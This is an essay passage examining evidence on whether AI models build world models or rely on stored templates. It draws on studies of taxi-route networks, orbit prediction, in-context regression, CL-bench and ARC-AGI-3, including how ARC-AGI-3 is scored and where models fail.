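Vafa and colleagues doubted that such checks were strict enough. They trained three networks on routes, written as compass directions, between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The true world model here is the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One network was trained only on shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest on a map with slightly altered distances, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

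All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of the pairs of places that were not in its training data.

The stricter check tests whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same corner. It should, because a driver's options depend on where she is and where she is going, not on how she got there. In the alternating sequence, similarly, only the last flip matters. The networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map that best fitted the third network's directions, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors alone would not explain this, because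 when they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

They also replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour, but always left the destination reachable.

| Training data | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
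| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first network navigated very well until it was forced off its usual roads. But coping with detours doesn't prove that a network has a good map either. The network trained on random wanderings coped even when half its turns were replaced, yet it often failed to treat two routes to the same corner as equivalent. Its training data were full of aimless turns, so the detours resembled routes it had been trained on. An alteration is a good test only if it takes the system outside its training data.

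### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses. Newton explained those paths with a law of gravity, which also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses do not. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. The researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

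They then trained the network a little further, on a modest number of examples, to give the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance does not appear at all. A simple comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right law every time, so the examples were good enough. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had a collection of narrow rules of thumb in place of one law.

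They found something similar in Othello. When they trained networks further to draw the current board, the drawn board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seemed to keep only as much of the board as they needed to list those moves. This partial information is still useful for some tasks. A network already trained on Othello learned to judge which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, against 75% for one that started from scratch.

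Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure with orbits to choices in the network's design. The earlier study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together in space, and it learned this badly. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead and added some noise in training. Given the last 100 positions, the new network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Given only the last two, it represented the ellipse less well and the force almost perfectly (about 0.999).

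This is a good answer to the claim that such networks cannot represent forces, but a weaker one to the original question. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew Newton's equation needs only two. Over a short step, the acceleration is roughly the next position, minus twice the current one, plus the one before. A network that predicts well from two positions therefore has to compute something close to the force, whether or not it would use that force in a new problem.

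More surprisingly, the network with the ellipses made the better predictions, so judging the models by falling error would have favoured Kepler's over Newton's. Low error on familiar cases shows only that a model fits those cases. To find out whether it captures the cause, researchers have to test it on cases where the two models disagree.

### Models formed during a task

Othello-GPT, the taxi networks and the orbit networks all formed their models in training, and even the force test in the orbit study involved extra training. These studies provide mixed evidence on whether networks store only templates after training. They do not show whether a system with fixed weights can form a model during a task.

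Two smaller experiments by the same researchers come closer. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models clues about which of three people sat in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency, so any model of the seating that it formed from the clues was patchy.

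In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet around its sun, with the force at 10 of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. They did this for five solar systems, and most of the answers were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data. The masses don't change within a solar system, so one known force is enough to determine the law's only unknown constant. The task therefore didn't require a new mental model, and the AI models failed either to select the right template or to apply it.

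*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger test of models formed during a task. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, each with its own hidden rules. A player first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no goal or score, and can reset it at any time. It then faces one of three challenges: filling in a hidden part of a scene, reaching a target arrangement, or spotting when a rule changes. The player knows the type of challenge in advance but not the details, so a habit that happens to earn points is of little use.

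The researchers tested 517 people and five AI models from 2025, and the people did better in all three types of challenge. The best of the five models, o3, scored 27.5%. Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, which scored 39.9% overall, with 55.8% on reaching targets, 44.2% on hidden scenes (where guessing would give about 17%) and 19.8% on spotting a changed rule. The human score of 90.2% is based on the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, which the researchers chose to represent someone making an effort. The gap between a typical participant and Opus 4.6 is therefore smaller than the difference between these scores. The results also predate Astra, which did far better than Opus 4.6 on other unfamiliar games.

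In some AutumnBench reasoning traces, the model identified a contradiction between a scene and the rule it had inferred, but still answered according to that rule. This evidence is less solid than the scores because it comes from reading traces.

The models also seem to explore less effectively than people. People often reset the world and then tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to vary one thing at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. People triggered 92.5% of a world's rules on average, while the five original models triggered between 69% and 83%. Four of those five models scored clearly higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules. Some of the failures may therefore come from poor experiments, since a player can't model a rule without having seen it at work.

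Whether error keeps falling during a task is easier to measure, though harder to interpret. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) followed five systems through 12 hours of work on 134 tasks. Average performance closely matched the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time spent, $S_{\max}$ is a ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time taken to get halfway to it and $\beta$ sets how steep the climb is. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ceiling of 0.55 and got halfway in 0.8 hours. GLM 5.1 had the highest ceiling, 0.63, but by the same formula it had reached only about 0.38 after 12 hours, so its ceiling is a projection.

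These systems improve as they work. A ceiling on that improvement might look like the excess loss that persists when a system can only select among existing templates, but it might equally reflect tasks that are too hard for other reasons. An average over 134 tasks can also hide the difference between a sudden insight in one task and slow tuning in another, since both would blend into the same smooth curve.

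Epoch AI, a research organisation, had agents play the card game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher. Epoch saw no evidence that learning from one playthrough to the next had improved over that year. This would be expected if newer models had better templates but were no better at adding new ones. However, the result comes from only one game. Outsiders also can't easily follow the trend any more, because Epoch stopped publishing interactive charts of these learning experiments in September 2026.

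### Nobody outside can check the training data

All five tests depend on knowing what the system already had. Li and colleagues could leave out a quarter of all Othello games because they assembled the training data themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can do the same for those companies' leading models, or even check whether a given puzzle was in the data. Outsiders also cannot alter these models' activations, so they cannot run the test that gave the clearest result for Othello-GPT.

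Suppose the stock holds 99 coins, with biases from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. The nearest stored coin is never more than 0.005 from the true bias, and for a coin near 0.65 the excess loss from selection is at most about 0.00005 nats per flip. Fitting would need roughly 9,000 flips to overtake selection. With a big enough stock, selection and fitting look the same in any experiment of reasonable length, and a system that already had alternation in its stock would seem to have constructed it.

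Warrier and colleagues keep some of their problems private so that they cannot leak into training data, but the training data can still contain similar problems. AutumnBench includes worlds that resemble Atari games and the old strategy game Nim, and any large collection of internet text will have plenty about both. Even a laboratory that searched its own data would have to decide how similar a training example must be before it counts as the template for an answer.

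Uncertainty about what the training data contained affects successes more than failures. Chollet can respond to any success by saying that the template must have been in the data. But when three models failed to apply Newton's law to a planet and its sun, there was no such doubt, because everyone knows the law was in their training data.

The most reliable way around the problem is to train a network on chosen data that leaves out whatever the network is supposed to discover, as Li and colleagues did. Few researchers can afford to do that with a large model, so the cleanest experiments use networks far smaller than Claude or GPT, and their results may not carry over to those models.

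## Can a fixed network learn a rule that its training did not contain?

Researchers can leave a task out of a small network's training data, freeze the network's weights after training, and then put a few worked examples of the task in its context. If the network learns the task from those examples alone, fixed weights do not limit a network to the cases it was trained on.

### Two accounts of in-context learning

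By 2023 there were two main explanations of how a frozen network learns from its context. Xie and colleagues proposed the first in 2021. In their account, training gives the network a range of tasks and an estimate of how common each one is. The network then infers which of those tasks probably produced the examples in its context and continues the text accordingly. This is Bayesian inference, as in the scheme of Ying and colleagues, but over tasks. If the range contains only the tasks in the training data, the network selects among them, with some blending while the evidence is weak.

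The second explanation is that the network runs a learning procedure inside its forward pass, the one-way computation from its first layer to its last. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues put this forward in detail in 2023, proposing that the procedure is gradient descent, the method of small corrections that developers use in training.

A short calculation shows how this could work without any change to the weights. Suppose that the context contains inputs $x_j$ with answers $y_j$, and that a very simple model predicts each answer as $w \cdot x_j$, starting from $w = 0$. One step of gradient descent on half the total squared error, with step size $\eta$, gives

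$$w = \eta \sum_j y_j x_j, \qquad\text{so the prediction for a new input } x \text{ is}\qquad \eta \sum_j y_j\,(x_j \cdot x).$$

Each earlier answer counts in proportion to how well its input matches the new one. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, use a very similar operation called attention, which compares the current token with earlier ones and adds up information from them according to how well they match. A layer of attention could therefore carry out the step, and several layers could carry out several steps. The little model $w$ would exist only in the activations.

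Showing that weights could do this does not show that training produces such weights. The two accounts imply different results on tasks missing from the training data.

### Few training tasks or many

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, put the two in direct competition. A task in their experiments is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The network sees a random list of eight numbers, $x_1$, followed by an answer, $y_1$, then a second list and answer, and so on up to sixteen. Every answer follows the same rule,

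$$y_k = w \cdot x_k + \varepsilon_k.$$

Each answer is the sum of the products of the numbers in $x_k$ and their counterparts in $w$, plus a little random noise $\varepsilon_k$ with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The network has to predict each answer from the pairs before it.

Before training, the researchers drew a fixed set of $M$ tasks at random from a bell-shaped distribution. Each training sequence used one of these tasks with fresh inputs and noise. To test the network, they drew new tasks from the same distribution. They could then compare its predictions with those of two ideal predictors.

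The first rival knows the $M$ training tasks and nothing else. It estimates the hidden list as a weighted average of the stored ones,

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

so a stored task loses weight very quickly as its errors add up. The second rival is ridge regression, a standard method in statistics, which allows for any list at all:

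$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs so far, one per row, $y$ holds the answers, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The $\sigma^2$ term pulls the estimate towards zero while there are few examples.

A case with one number instead of eight shows how differently they behave. Suppose the stock holds slopes of $-1$, $0.5$ and $2$, while the true slope is $1.2$. The first example has an input of 1, every later one has an input of 2, and the noise happens to be zero.

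| Examples seen | Estimate from stored slopes | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 1.18 |

The first rival does well at first because a blend of 0.5 and 2 happens to be close to the true slope. More evidence then makes it worse, because it puts more and more weight on a slope of 0.5, while ridge regression keeps improving. The system with three stored coins had the same problem as the first rival.

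With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the first rival, doing very well on tasks from training and badly on new ones, as the selection account predicts. With more tasks, its behavior began to differ from that rival's, and with enough of them, its predictions on new tasks closely matched those of ridge regression.

This is odd, because every training sequence came from one of the $M$ tasks, so the first rival, which has memorised them all, has the lowest possible training error. Raventós and colleagues increased the number of sequences per task while keeping the tasks fixed. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra practice pushed the network towards memorising the tasks, as one would expect. Above the threshold, it pushed the network towards ridge regression, even though this left the training error higher than it could have been. Too little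 repetition does not explain the result, since each of 32,768 tasks would have come up about 3,900 times in the standard run.

The network might still have been selecting among stored tasks but blurring them together because there were too many to tell apart. The researchers gave the first rival the same handicap by replacing each stored task with a small cloud of similar ones, using the cloud size that worked best on new tasks, and the network still beat it. Another possibility is that the network would have memorised the tasks with longer training. A smaller network has a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and four times as much training did not move it. Below the threshold, these small networks approached ridge regression early on and then drifted back to the stored tasks. Above it, they were still approaching ridge regression when training stopped, though no finite run can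 rule out a later drift.

The threshold also rose slowly as the tasks became harder. It was roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks for lists of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, whereas the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with list length. A network that handled new tasks by relying on similar stored ones would need to store exponentially more tasks too. Making the small network deeper or wider raised its threshold, presumably because it had more room to memorise, but widening the standard network made no difference.

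A network with fixed weights can therefore learn a rule that was not in its training data, and this network does more than select among cases it has met. But only the numbers in the rule are new. Every training and test sequence followed a linear rule with eight slots. Training gave the network this one kind of model and an excellent procedure for filling the slots, so this is a clear case of fitting. Raventós and colleagues call the test tasks "fundamentally new", but I would only accept that for the numbers, because nothing in the experiment suggests that the network could learn a rule in which the answers depended on the square of an input.

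It is also unclear how the result applies to language, because nobody knows how to divide internet text into tasks and count them.

### Bayesian updating without a short list

Ridge regression is also a form of Bayesian inference. It gives the best estimate if you start out believing that any list of numbers is possible and that small numbers are more likely than large ones. The network above the threshold was therefore "non-Bayesian" only with respect to the tasks in its training data. So evidence that a model updates its beliefs in a Bayesian way doesn't show whether it is choosing from a short list or searching a vast space.

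Vishal Misra describes a map that models can explore but not redraw, and the work behind that description bears on this question. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) summarises earlier experiments with small transformers on problems with calculable exact answers. In one, the network had to learn a random pairing of symbols from examples. Ten symbols allow about 3.6 million pairings, too many to memorise. After six pairs, a new symbol has four possible partners left, so an ideal predictor would be uncertain by $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The networks' uncertainty was within 0.1 bits of the ideal on average.

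The researchers then looked for traces of the same process in released language models from the Pythia, Phi-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. They measured the last layer's value vectors, which hold the information that attention adds up. These vectors lay largely along a single axis, and a prompt's position on the axis correlated strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token. When all the prompts came from one subject, such as mathematics, two directions typically accounted for 70 to 95% of the variation. In another test, prompts included up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", and a prompt's position moved along the axis as the number of examples grew.

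They also removed the axis from the activations of Pythia-410M, a small model, which destroyed the geometry around it but did not damage the model's Bayesian-like behaviour to the same degree. The axis therefore reflects that behaviour more than it produces it. In the equivalent test on Othello-GPT, by contrast, changing the represented board changed the predicted moves.

These measurements are consistent with Misra's view but do not establish its most important part. The small networks were trained on pairings and updated their beliefs about pairings, while the language models updated theirs about the meanings of ordinary words. In both cases, the models were selecting or fitting within a space of possibilities that training had supplied. None of the problems lay outside that space, so the experiments cannot show how a model would handle one that did.

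### Maps that the models form but do not use

Language models can also learn an arrangement that exists only in their context. In an experiment published in 2025, Core Francisco Park and colleagues placed common, unrelated words at random on a grid. They gave the model only a long walk across the grid, written as a list in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. As the walk went on, the model's representations of the words changed until neighbours on the grid were also close together in the activations.

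Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced this effect in four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights. One of their measures compares the distances between neighbours with the distances between all pairs of words:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2},$$

where $h_i$ is the average representation of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The value fell as the context grew longer.

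The layout is new, because the researchers shuffled the words each time. It is less clear whether it amounts to a mental model. If each word's representation merely absorbed some information from the words around it, the representations of neighbouring words would become more similar even if the model couldn't use the resulting layout. Lepori and colleagues therefore asked whether the models could use it, and they call a representation "inert" if it is present but does not affect the answer.

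In the first test, the models had to give the next word of a walk. They reliably gave a valid word when they could continue the walk directly, but did poorly when the same walk came in a user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer. The layout in the activations was equally good in both cases.

A second task required more of the map. After the walk, the model saw up to ten pairs of words that followed a hidden rule, such as "go two squares down", and had to apply the rule to another word. The open models did best on a four-by-four grid, at about 40%. They did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, with some scoring above 75% on that grid, so the rule was not their main difficulty. Without the coordinates, the words had lost much of their grid-like arrangement by the time they appeared in the examples.

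Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which write reasoning traces, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models scored close to 100% when given the coordinates. When asked to describe the arrangement behind a walk, they often recognised a grid of the right size, though the grading was lenient and did not check where they placed each word. Hints about the grid improved the scores, but not to 100%.

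Most of these reasoning models could give a valid next word on a grid, which requires only a list of each word's neighbours. Going two squares down requires a map. A patient person with pencil and paper could solve the problem, because the neighbours determine the whole grid except its orientation, and the examples supply that. Grids are also everywhere in the training data, so a model only has to fit a familiar kind of map to new words. The template view allows for models doing this, but these 2025 models still mostly failed. As with Newton's law, they had a template but struggled to apply it.

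### Copying an example or applying a definition

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a simpler ability develops during training. Each prompt defines four made-up word endings. In one prompt, "-or" means big, "-il" small, "-um" one and "-nak" many. The prompt then shows three of the four combinations on invented words, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and asks for the word for many big wugs. A model that applies the definitions would answer "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the closest example would answer "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so no model can have memorised the answer.

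Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the correct one and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. To find out what each model relied on, the researchers blocked its attention to chosen parts of the prompt. In models that copied, blocking attention to the ending in the closest example had the larger effect on the answer. In models that applied the definitions, blocking attention to the word "many" in the question had the larger effect.

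OLMo-2-7B's developers had released many snapshots from its training, which let Yang and colleagues date the change. The requested word became more influential than the closest example between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The model's accuracy at picking the right form out of four rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could write the form unaided only at about 3.6 trillion. For most of that time it could already recover each ending and reproduce the combinations shown in the prompt, and it learned to put two endings together in a new combination last. Eleven of sixteen other series of snapshots never reached the standard for accuracy.

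The researchers then tried to produce the ability in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model that copied. Further training on ordinary passages that define a term and use it later made no difference. In a smaller version of the model, suppressing the parts of the network that favoured copying stopped them from attending to the example, but the correct answer did not appear. When artificial documents that define endings and then ask about them made up 3% of the training text, the model went from copying to writing the correct form nearly every time. In the smaller model, documents that asked only about combinations already shown worked just as well as documents that asked about missing ones.

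The new skill transferred little to other tasks. With adapters (small sets of extra weights) trained on the same documents, five larger models scored nearly perfectly on the endings but did not reliably improve on other tests of combining parts. Training SmolLM2-1.7B on a different set of exercises, made from real documents, taught it to follow made-up category labels and raised its accuracy on one set of questions by 17.6 points, but did not improve its performance on the endings.

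A model that writes "wug-or-nak" has applied a rule it learned from the prompt and produced a form it had never seen. But the prompt showed the pattern of a stem with two endings, and the model only had to fill the slots, so this too is a case of fitting. The training experiments give the template view some of its best support, because the models learned to fill this kind of slot by practicing on very similar ones. However, these experiments used models of at most 8 billion weights and artificial documents in the same format as the test, so it remains open whether larger models with more varied training learn something more general.

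### Learning from a document

CL-bench, a test from Tencent and Fudan University, requires much larger models to learn from much longer material. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have, and set 1,899 tasks on them. Some contexts are entirely invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country with its own precedents. Others alter real material or draw on very specialised or recent documents. As a check, the researchers gave one model the tasks without the contexts, and it solved fewer than 1%.

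With the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 solved the most, at 23.7%. An answer had to satisfy every item on a checklist, and the average checklist had 16.6 items. This standard is strict, because a model with an independent 95% chance of satisfying each item would pass a task with a checklist of average length only about 43% of the time.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which GPT-5.1 passed 22.55% of the tasks but 76% of the individual items. Among the tasks it failed by a single item, about three quarters of the missed items concerned a local requirement, such as a format or a special case, rather than a fact. In one example, a model has to notice that an event number is missing from a log and record the gap with an exact phrase given in the context, and it fails if it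 finds the gap but leaves out the phrase.

They then had the model list the context's requirements before answering, check its draft against the list and fix it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%. Although the model never saw the checklist, its lists covered 94.4% of the relevant items. So the model could find nearly all the requirements when told to look, but often failed to apply them when it answered directly. Lepori and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model has picked up and what it uses.

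Most of CL-bench tests whether a model can apply rules that someone has written out for it. Models score higher with the contexts than without them, which is good evidence that a system with fixed weights can learn new rules. But a player who reads the rules of Lines of Action does not have to construct a mental model of the game, because the rules provide it.

The exception is the category where the model has to find patterns in data or work within a simulation. Dou and colleagues report an average of 11.8% there, about 6 points below the other categories, and conclude that finding laws is harder for models than applying them. But on contexts made up of experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, both better than their overall scores. Observational records and simulations brought the average down. Models may find experiments easier because the laws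 behind them are often variations on known physics, as in a task about electrons spiralling through a magnetic field. In that case the model has to recognise the kind of law and work out its values, which is again a form of fitting.

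## Do AI systems work out the rules of games they have never seen?

ARC-AGI-3, the third of ARC Prize's tests, puts the model in an unfamiliar game with no instructions or stated objective, whereas most of CL-bench gives the model its rules in writing. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, one model had reached 62.7% under much the same conditions. In between, OpenAI found that the software running the test had been discarding part of its model's reasoning, which makes the early scores harder to interpret.

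### A game with no instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes 135 games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A game may use up to five keys, an undo action and clicks on single cells, and the player has to find out what each control does. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. AI systems receive the grid as text. At launch, they learned from the prompt only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and how to send a move, so they had to infer what would count as winning.

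The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only the ideas that the earlier ARC puzzles relied on, plus some intuitive physics and the idea that some objects have goals. Each game has several mechanics and a series of levels. The first level is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. A player who misunderstands the rules may therefore pass the first level but should struggle soon afterwards.

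ARC Prize also checked that players could not get far by luck. It aimed to reject any level that random moves solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, but was more lenient with opening levels. Random play solves the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

Every game also had to be new, compared both with existing video games and with the rest of the collection. As a practical check, ARC Prize compared programs that solve the games. Write $|p_A|$ and $|p_B|$ for the lengths of separate programs that solve games A and B, and $|p_{AB}|$ for the length of a single program that solves both. The two games are probably too similar if

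$$|p_{AB}| \le \tfrac12\big(|p_A| + |p_B|\big).$$

This check removes near-copies but lets through games that share most of their mechanics. Suppose each game's solution takes 100 lines and the two have 80 lines in common. A joint program needs those 80 lines plus 20 more for each game, or 120 in total. That is only 40% shorter than the 200 lines of the separate programs, so both games pass. If the separate programs are already as short as possible, a joint program can't be shorter than the longer of the two, and the only pairs that fail are those that one program solves unchanged. The check also can't show how different a game is from anything in a model's training data.

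To make special preparation harder, ARC Prize published only 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a prize competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the foundation's earlier tests, explains that unpublished problems are meant to reduce the risk that a model has seen the test or been fitted too closely to it. The semi-private games still have to pass through the model companies' servers. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, but accepts that some may leak over time.

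The foundation's documents conflict on which games are harder. The paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, with few mechanics in common, while the later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Either way, a score on one set can't be used in place of a score on another.

### Counting moves

The test measures action efficiency, meaning how few moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game compared with people playing it for the first time. To get the human figures, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each game had ten players, who each got one attempt and no instructions. Half the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

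ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one. A typical person would not solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from the play records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

For each level, the human baseline $h$ is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. (With an even number of people, ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two.) People who gave up do not affect the baseline. If an AI system completes the level in $a$ moves, *ARC-AGI-3* gives its score as

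$$S = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the baseline is 20 moves. A system that also takes 20 moves scores 100% for the level. One that takes 40 has an efficiency of 0.5 and scores $0.5^2$, or 25%. One that takes 100 scores 4%, and its run ends at about that point, because ARC Prize stops a system that has made five times as many moves as the median person. Squaring the efficiency heavily penalizes systems that eventually succeed by trying everything.

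The cap of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from distorting the total. The maximum score for a level is 115% according to the paper's text, but squaring the cap gives about 132%. The discrepancy affects only systems that need fewer moves than people.

Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the system completes the first $k$, the score for the game is

$$E = \min\!\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right),$$

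where $S_l$ is the score for level $l$, or zero if the system did not complete it. Take a game of five levels, in which the system scores 100% on the first, 25% on the second and 36% on the third, then gets stuck. The second term is

$$\frac{1(1.00) + 2(0.25) + 3(0.36)}{15} \approx 0.17,$$

so the system scores about 17% for the game. The first term is $6/15$, or 40%, which is the most that any system could score without completing the fourth level. The overall result is the average over all the games.

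Only a system's moves count toward its score. Writing a hundred pages of reasoning before a move doesn't lower the score, so it measures how much experience of a game a system needs, not how much computation it uses.

### Known games in place of new ones

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.40%), GPT-5.4 (0.20%) and Grok 4.20 (0.10%). A system that completed only the first level of a five-level game, at human speed, would score $1/15$, or about 6.7%, for that game. Opus 4.6's overall score is about what a system would get if it did this in four of the 55 games and scored zero in the rest.

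The models could read the grids and send valid moves. In a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. The harness's designers had developed it on three public games. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that scores from specially built harnesses reflect the ingenuity of their designers, and decided to exclude them from its official results.

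ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures in 160 runs by two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

In the most frequent failure, a model identified what a control did but never fitted that fact into a rule for the whole game. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a container the right way and then dip it in paint to reproduce a target in the top left corner. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move, and had observed another key pour or dip the paint by its sixth. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored zero.

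GPT-5.5 failed the same game by mistaking it for something familiar. It reasoned as though it were playing a falling-sand game or Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colours. ARC Prize found this second kind of failure across many runs. The models explained new games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and others, then used their moves to test for features of those games that the new ones lacked.

The third failure was winning a level on a false theory. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while acting on the theory that a click teleported the character it was controlling. This worked well enough to win that level, but the second required matching shapes and pushing things. By then, Opus 4.7 had turned the theory into a rule that each target needed a click to fill it, and it never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game.

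Opus 4.7 found mechanics quickly but settled on an idea too early, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas without settling on any. In ar25, a game where movements are mirrored, GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirror effect but then suggested the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

This is some of the best evidence for the template view. A system that can only fill in templates should force an unfamiliar problem into the nearest template, and both models did that repeatedly, sometimes after seeing evidence against it. The study has weaknesses, though. Coding agents first compared the models' reasoning with a written solution to each game, and a person then checked their findings. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs with a setup meant to draw out explanations. The write-up gives examples of the failures but does not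 count them.

### Thinking that the harness discarded

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in July. This was a large improvement, but OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had completed a Pokémon game did so badly at simple grid games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

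The harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest material once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 grids. Opus 4.7 had made 37 moves on the first level of ka59 alone.

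OpenAI reran Sol on the 25 public games, this time keeping the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarising long histories instead of cutting them off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels.

OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, and it ran the experiment itself on games that anyone can study. But the model and the games were the same in both conditions, so any prior knowledge of the games should have helped Sol in both. The published scores combine the two changes and don't show how much each contributed.

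The result matters for the dispute because a harness that deletes an AI system's reasoning may also delete the mental model of the game that the test is meant to detect. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering which game it was playing, as one would expect if its reasoning were deleted after each turn. Deleted reasoning explains Opus 4.7's mistake in ka59 less well, since that system held on to a theory for too long.

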